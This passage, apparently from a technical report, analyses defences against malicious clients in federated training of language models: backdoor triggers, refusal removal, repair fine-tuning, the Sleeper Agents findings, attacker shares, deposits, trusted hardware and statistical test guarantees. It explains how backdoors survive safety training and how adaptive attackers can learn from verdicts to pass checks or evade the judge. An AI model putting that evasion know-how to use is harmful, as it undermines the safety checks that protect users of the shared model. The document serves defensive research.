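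All of these backdoors added the same misleading sentence to the model's answers. The method's rationale depends on many inputs leading to one output, so it may not work against a backdoor that removes refusals. The trigger scanner and BAIT share this limitation.

Zhao and colleagues assume that every client is honest, so their method can't stop a malicious client, which could skip the filter. They propose combining the method with a server-side defence against harmful updates, so that each covers a different source of harm.

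A client can also use a safety judge to remove harmful answers from its data. This is simpler and may catch openly harmful examples that contain no trigger, but the judge has the same error rates as in the harmful-output check. If WildGuard wrongly flags 12 percent of safe answers, as in Eiras and colleagues' original sample, a client with 500 safe examples would lose 60 of them. A medical or legal project could lose more, because its ordinary answers more often touch on sensitive subjects.

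### Repairing the combined model

The server can also leave the updates unchanged and retrain the final model to refuse harmful requests. Ye and colleagues did this with 1,000 examples and 500 training steps, about a sixth of the steps in the federated run. The examples paired harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. The server took them from an existing dataset, had another language model write them, or reminded the attacked model to answer safely and had it write them.

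The table shows the percentage of answers that MD-Judge classified as safe. The last three columns give the results for the attacked model after repair with each source of examples.

| Honest data | Malicious data | No attack | Attacked | Existing dataset | Another model | Attacked model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.15 | 25.96 | 44.23 | 84.23 | 72.88 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Machine-written | 66.15 | 11.35 | 34.32 | 83.08 | 72.69 |
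| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.27 | 12.31 | 17.50 | 82.12 | 57.69 |
| WildChat | Machine-written | 43.27 | 5.78 | 13.27 | 72.50 | 62.12 |

Examples from another model worked best and made the attacked models safer than unrepaired models trained without malicious clients. The existing dataset helped much less. Repair with examples from another model also left performance on ordinary tasks about the same. With the first combination of data, for instance, the MT-Bench score rose from 4.14 to 4.23, but it fell to 3.73 when the attacked model wrote its own examples.

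The same repair raised the MD-Judge score of an unattacked WildChat model from 43 to 75 percent, between the scores of the two attacked WildChat models after repair. Final safety therefore seems to depend more on the repair than on whether there was an attack. The aggregation rule also made little difference, since models built with seven different rules all scored between 82 and 88 percent after repair.

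Repair has practical advantages over the other defences. The server doesn't need to know which clients are malicious, so in principle repair doesn't require an honest majority. Repair also works with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the combined model. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, it remained effective when 40 percent of clients were malicious and in federations of 50 and 100 clients.

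Repair still leaves substantial risk. Even for the best repaired model in the table, MD-Judge classified the answers to 82 of 520 harmful requests as unsafe. Repair at the end of a run also doesn't fix earlier global models that clients may have kept. The server could repair the model after every round, but this would take more computation, and honest clients' training might weaken the refusals again between repairs.

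### Whether repair removes a hidden trigger

Ye and colleagues' malicious clients made the model less safe on ordinary harmful requests. The repair examples contained the same kind of request, so training on them could correct the model's unsafe answers. A backdoored model that refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present would already answer most repair examples safely. Training would then change the model very little and might leave its response to the trigger intact.

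In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors. They built models with backdoors, including some that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The backdoors could survive all three and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

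These experiments show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it usually fails. The researchers built the models to test whether backdoors persist and trained them in one place, whereas a backdoor in a federated run would also have to survive averaging and later rounds. The models are also old, and later work has had more success removing backdoors in some cases.

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to misbehave when given news from after their training data ended. Ordinary training on helpful and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors but poorly against ones with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model tested. How well repair works may therefore depend on the type of trigger, which the server's operator doesn't know.

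*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to repair a backdoored model without knowing the trigger. The method searches for a change in the model's internal activity that brings out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. It almost eliminated the backdoors in the paper's tests. It relies on triggered inputs shifting the model's internal activity in similar ways, and the defender must describe the unwanted behaviour. The server's operator can describe harmful answers, but would have more trouble describing an unsuspected slant against a person or product.

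Chen and colleagues tried to plant harmful answers in their models, which answered many harmful requests even without the trigger. These models might therefore be easier to repair than the backdoored ones in *Sleeper Agents*. Training them to refuse those requests might also weaken their response to the trigger, though nobody has tested this on them. The OLMo model that Hughes and colleagues built is a harder case, because it almost never gave harmful answers without its trigger, so training on ordinary repair examples would have little to correct. Passing the harmful-output check after the repair wouldn't show that the repair had worked, because the model would have passed before it too.

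## Which assumptions would make the two checks enough

A guarantee against every possible attacker is out of reach, but a project may need one only for the attackers it expects and the ways people will use its model. Six premises would together let the two checks provide it:

1. The server is honest, runs both checks in every round and sees each client's complete update.
2. Its test inputs represent all the inputs that the model will meet in use, including any that an attacker will send later.
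3. The judge is accurate enough, and the server knows its error rates.
4. Clients don't design their updates to pass the checks.
5. If every accepted update passes the checks, the combined model is safe too.
6. A client that the server expels can't come back under another name.

Under these assumptions, the server tests every update on inputs like those users will send, and the judge recognises harmful answers, so a model that passes will rarely give harmful answers in use. The combined model is then safe as well. The server permanently excludes any client that fails, so a client can't keep submitting harmful updates until one passes. This argument relies mainly on the harmful-output check, while the task-performance check keeps out updates that break the model or make it refuse ordinary requests.

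| Premise | What fails without it | How plausible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Honest server that sees every update | The checks may never run, or can't identify who sent a harmful update | Good when one trusted organisation runs the project without secure aggregation |
| Test inputs match use | A clean result no longer limits the harmful rate for people who know a trigger | Reasonable for ordinary users, but not for attackers if the model accepts free text |
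| Accurate judge | The server can't turn a number of flags into a harmful rate | Achievable with enough hand-labelled answers, but harder in specialised fields |
| No adaptation | Detection rates measured on careless attackers no longer apply | Reasonable for accidents, but not for anyone who has read about the checks |
| Safe parts make a safe whole | The released model can be unsafe even if every update passed | Unreliable, but the server can test the combined model instead |
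| No return after expulsion | An attacker gets as many attempts as it can afford | Good under contract, poor where anyone can register |

The assumptions about test inputs and adaptation can partly replace each other. If the server's questions cover only ordinary use, the checks are enough only when clients don't adapt to them. If the questions covered everything an attacker will ever send, the checks would be enough even if clients knew all about them, as long as clients hadn't seen the questions in advance.

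### How many clients an attacker can control

The attacker controls 30 percent of clients in Ye and colleagues' experiments and in the main tests in *Safe-FedLLM*. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that such shares are unrealistic for commercial systems. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25 percent of them.

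Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker plausible. One only feeds bad data to a client's normal software and might compromise 0.1 percent of clients. The other breaks into devices to write the updates directly and might compromise 0.01 percent. These figures come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of real attacks. In a system of a billion phones, 0.01 percent is 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at the paper's price of about $25 each. The attacker would also need engineers to keep up with changes to the app, and could instead use the same phones to steal passwords or commit advertising fraud.

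Later papers allow for a larger share of malicious clients. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) treats 5 percent as realistic for clients that train on bad data and 1 percent for clients that alter their updates, which are 50 and 100 times the earlier figures. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree that research often overstates the danger but still argue for testing with 1 to 10 percent of clients malicious.

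These differences matter a lot over a long training run. The table assumes 1,000 rounds with 50 randomly chosen clients in each. The last column shows the final value of the weight that each malicious client moves from 0 to 1 in the earlier example, if honest training undoes none of the change.

| Malicious share | Who considers it realistic | Malicious updates in the run | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
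| 0.01% | Shejwalkar and colleagues, for altered updates | 5 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | Shejwalkar and colleagues, for bad data | 50 | 0.64 |
| 1% | *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection*, for altered updates | 500 | Nearly 1 |
| 10% | Chen, Zhao and colleagues, as an upper limit | 5,000 | Nearly 1 |

With five malicious updates in 1,000 rounds, honest training would need to undo only a small part of their effect each round for almost none of it to remain at the end. But with 500, a malicious update arrives every other round on average.

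Chen, Zhao and colleagues also argue that random selection makes a sustained attack almost impossible. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, the chance that it picks a particular client in five given rounds in a row is one in 100,000. But if an attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, the chance that at least one of them is picked in each of those rounds is 13 percent.

None of these papers tested the safety of a chat model. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that lower a model's accuracy on all inputs, and concluded that federated learning is highly robust. But under plain averaging, altered updates from 0.01 percent of clients lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4 to 73.4 percent. With simple defences, such as a limit on the size of each update, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even with 1 percent malicious clients. That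 result is less reassuring for safety, because a small update can still remove refusals.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the provider already keeps out fake accounts. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept this for large services such as Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri, but not for every app. Fake clients are much cheaper for an attacker than compromised genuine ones. In their example, an attacker can buy control of a device for $1, but only one device in 100 runs the right app, so 100 genuine clients cost $10,000, while 100 fake ones cost $100. An estimate of 0.01 percent is therefore of little use to an operator that cannot stop people from registering fake clients.

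### Hospitals, phones and paid strangers

In most federated projects, every client receives the global model and can retrain its own copy to answer any request. The checks can't prevent that, so someone who only wants a harmful model for private use has no reason to attack the training. The checks protect the other people who use the shared model, and how well they do so depends on the kind of project.

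| | Firms under contract | Anonymous devices | Open run that pays contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to about 100 | Thousands to billions | At least 70 over the Covenant-72B run |
| One client's share of a round | 10% with ten firms | 2% with 50 devices a round | About 6% on average in Covenant-72B |
| Return after expulsion | Difficult | Possible unless accounts are hard to create | Possible by registering again |
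| Who has the training data | The clients | The clients | The organisers |

The percentage of malicious clients is not very informative when only a few hospitals train a model together, because one malicious hospital among ten already supplies a tenth of the updates in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates unlikely to be a major risk in such projects, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. In their tests, bad data had no effect in this setting, even under plain averaging. That result doesn't carry over to safety, because in one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, one malicious client in ten was enough to make the model much less safe.

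Contracts make some of the assumptions much more plausible. Members know who runs the server, an expelled hospital can't easily return under another name, and a member that sends harmful updates may have to pay for the damage. But a contract doesn't stop a careless or malicious employee from corrupting a hospital's data. If each of 20 members has a 1 percent chance of such an incident during a run, the chance of at least one is 18 percent.

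When clients are anonymous devices, each has less influence but is harder to check. Testing all 50 clients in each of 1,000 rounds with 520 questions would take 26 million answers, while testing only the combined model would take 520,000. The server may also be unable to see individual updates if the platform uses secure aggregation, which four of the nine industry platforms in Chen, Zhao and colleagues' list of federated learning platforms offer. Only three of the 14 platforms on the list are listed as having a rule such as Krum that limits the influence of malicious updates, so most operators would have to add such a defence themselves.

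Open runs give each participant a large share of the average. Covenant-72B's hardware requirement makes it expensive to join under many names, but anyone who can afford one suitable machine supplies about 6 percent of the average in a round. Lidin and colleagues also note that registered identities can be transferred, so the current holder of an identity with a long record of good work may not have done that work.

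The payment rule in the earlier run with a 1.2-billion-weight model discourages people who want money from splitting their hardware between several identities. But Lidin and colleagues counted each of the 15 highest scorers equally in the average, so several high-scoring identities had more influence than one. The payment rule may therefore not deter someone who wants to change the model.

In an open run, it is also less clear who the honest server is. Several validators scored participants in the 1.2-billion-weight run, and each had put up tokens that it could lose for dishonest behaviour. To keep the system simple, the validator with the most tokens at stake decided whose updates counted, so the assumption of an honest server depended largely on that validator. When Covenant AI left the Bittensor network, its founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of having much more control than the public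 believed. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, the allegations had not been independently confirmed.

### Secret and changing questions

Secret questions keep clients from preparing for the test, though they don't help the server find an unknown trigger. A server that uses the same questions every round loses some of this protection, because clients can learn from its verdicts. Suppose a client has sent $k$ updates and knows only which ones the server accepted. There are at most $2^k$ possible series of verdicts, so its strategy can lead to at most $2^k$ different next updates. If the judge is perfect and the server rejects an update at the first flag, the chance that any of these updates has a harmful rate above $p$ and still passes $n$ questions is at most

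$$2^k (1-p)^n .$$

After a clean result on 520 questions, the upper limit on the harmful rate is 0.58 percent if the client has seen no earlier verdicts, 1.9 percent if it has seen 10, and 13 percent if it has seen 100. The increase is a worst case, and most clients would learn far less from the verdicts.

Expelling clients after their first rejection solves this problem in theory. Any client still in the run has seen only acceptances, so only one series of verdicts is possible and the limit for its next update stays at 0.58 percent. This works only if expelled clients can't return or share what they learned. It also expels honest clients when the judge wrongly rejects an update.

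The server can avoid the problem by drawing new questions after each round's updates arrive, as Zeno does with its test examples. It can use the same questions for every client in a round, so 100 rounds of 520 questions require 52,000 in total. A language model could write them, but it may leave out the same kinds of request every time.

A language model could also choose questions based on earlier answers. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that uses a set of tools to examine the original model, the fine-tuned model and the training data, then gives a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions include looking for harmful answers to harmless requests, which the harmful-output check doesn't cover. In a federated project, the agent would have to work without the training data.

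### Verified identities and deposits

Verifying a client's identity shows who is responsible for an update, but not whether the update is safe. It can make expulsion permanent and limit each person or firm to one client. Hospitals under contract already have this protection. Open runs would have to add identity checks, which conflicts with their aim of letting anyone take part. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on know-your-customer schemes, which require providers of computing power to identify their users, was too slow to stop people from evading oversight of large training runs.

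Some open networks try to make fake identities harder to create or less influential without finding out who is behind them. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) tests several ways of voting on whether to accept a new model. Giving every identity one vote fails once fake identities outnumber honest ones. Another method requires each new identity to solve a puzzle that takes five seconds of computation, but one processor can solve enough puzzles for 1,000 identities in 83 minutes. Giving more weight to voters with a record of useful contributions worked better in the paper's tests, though a patient attacker could build up a good record first or buy an identity that already has one.

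A deposit that clients lose when the server catches them can deter attackers who care about money. Suppose an attacker gains $G$ from a successful attack and loses a deposit $D$ if the server catches it, which happens with probability $d$. The attack loses money on average if

$$dD > (1-d)G .$$

At the 7 percent detection rate that Tang and colleagues report, the deposit has to be more than 13 times the possible gain. A deposit that large would also discourage many honest clients, who could lose it to a false alarm. The project would also have to hold deposits long after training ends, because a hidden trigger may not be discovered until someone uses it.

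The penalty rule also affects how many identities an attacker will create. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) studies blockchain deposits, part of which the network takes after an attack. In one example, a participant splits a deposit of 1.5 units into 1.4 and 0.1 and attacks with only the larger part. This lowers the participant's penalty from 1.398 to about 1.36 and raises the other attackers' penalties. A training project could have a similar problem if it penalised only the identity it caught and not the same owner's others.

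### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement that identifies the program, a process called attestation. The statement can also include a fingerprint of the training data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. If the hardware is secure and the server trusts its manufacturer, the server can verify that a client ran the approved training program on a particular set of data. Clients could verify in the same way that the server ran both checks.

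Attestation could also help where secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. The client's protected hardware could run the checks and sign the result, so the server wouldn't need to see the update. The client would then have to do all the computation for the checks and keep the test questions and the judge inside that hardware.

Few federated learning platforms offer trusted hardware. Of the 14 that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list, only Huawei's does. Some companies that run open training projects are starting to use or promise it. 0G Labs (2026) announced in March that it had begun retraining a model with 107 billion weights, and that trusted hardware would help outsiders verify the work. The company's press release describes a plan, so it isn't evidence that the method works at that scale or costs little.

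Attestation would still narrow the threat model, because a client that can run only the approved program can't write the weights directly and has to attack through its data. Kaneko's theorem depends on this restriction, which the two checks can't establish.

Correct computation on harmful data still produces a harmful update. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even fine-tuning on purely benign examples can weaken a chat model's safety training. A server could therefore verify the program, approve all the data and still receive an update that makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The harmful-output check remains useful in this case because nobody has designed the update to evade it.

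### Proofs of training

A client can also prove, without special hardware, that it trained correctly. In a method called proof of learning, the server repeats part of the client's training and compares the results. In the Covenant-72B run, each client trained for 30 steps per round. Repeating three of these steps takes a tenth of the client's computation and would expose a client that departed from the prescribed training in every step. If the client departed in only one step, the server would have a 10 percent chance of repeating that step.

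Moving the necessary data is a bigger obstacle at this scale. To repeat a step, the server needs the client's weights at that point and the two running averages the training method keeps for each weight. For 72 billion weights, this comes to 864 gigabytes at four bytes per number. At the upload speed Lidin and colleagues planned for, 110 megabits per second, one transfer would take more than 17 hours, whereas a round of training took about 20 minutes.

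LoRA updates are small, so the same information may take only seconds to send. But in federated fine-tuning, the server can't repeat the training because it doesn't have the client's private data. In geo-distributed pretraining, the data is shared, and the method's problem is instead that the updates are very large.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle verify a client's training on private data without revealing the data. For a model with 7 billion weights, the proof would have to cover tens of billions of arithmetic operations for every word piece the client trains on, which makes it far more demanding than a proof that an update is below a certain size.

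Lidin and colleagues point out that existing methods verify that a client performed exactly the prescribed computation, but contributors to open runs may send a more useful update by choosing more data or better settings. Their payment system rewards such improvements, while requiring a strict proof would rule them out. Like attestation, a proof of correct training also doesn't show that the resulting model is safe.

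### What the server can guarantee

If the server tests each combined model before releasing it, several of the premises become unnecessary, because the server no longer has to infer the model's safety from the safety of the individual updates. If it draws new questions after combining the updates, clients can't prepare for them, regardless of who the clients are or how often they return. Clients can still exploit gaps in the questions or weaknesses in the judge, so the guarantee requires an honest server, questions that match how the model will be used, and a judge with known error rates. Permanently expelling malicious clients still matters, because one that keeps returning could make every round fail and prevent the run from finishing.

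Suppose the server asks 2,000 questions per round and passes a model with no more than 72 flagged answers. The judge catches 80 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe ones, and its errors are independent. A model that gives harmful answers 5 percent of the time then has less than a one in 10,000 chance of passing, and an entirely safe model has less than a one in 10,000 chance of failing. Over 100 rounds, the test needs 200,000 answers, and the probability of releasing any model with a harmful rate of 5 percent or more is below 1 percent. Lowering the detectable harmful rate from 5 to 1 percent with similar confidence would take more than 20,000 questions per round.

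This is the strong claim with $\tau$ at 5 percent and $\delta$ at 1 percent, but it holds against attackers only if the questions represent the inputs they will send. A project can meet that condition by restricting what users can enter. Suppose a hospital's model accepts no free text, and staff choose one of 20 symptoms, one of five age groups and one of ten durations. There are only 1,000 possible inputs, so the server can test every one, several times if the answers vary. The test then includes every possible trigger. The server can't test every input to a chat model that accepts any text.

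For such a chat model, the same calculation supports a weaker guarantee. Let $h_0(w)$ be the harmful rate on the distribution of inputs that the server samples, such as the harmful requests it expects from ordinary users. The test still makes it unlikely that the server releases a model with $h_0(w)$ of 5 percent or more, even if malicious clients know how the checks work and control most of the updates. An adaptive attacker may teach the model to write harmful answers that the judge tends to miss, so the server has to measure the judge's error rates by having people label the released model's answers.

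The weaker guarantee also limits the harm from triggers that ordinary users enter by accident. If $h_0(w)$ is below 5 percent, a trigger that always produces a harmful answer appears in fewer than 5 percent of the sampled inputs. But someone who knows the trigger can put it in every request and may get harmful answers 100 percent of the time.
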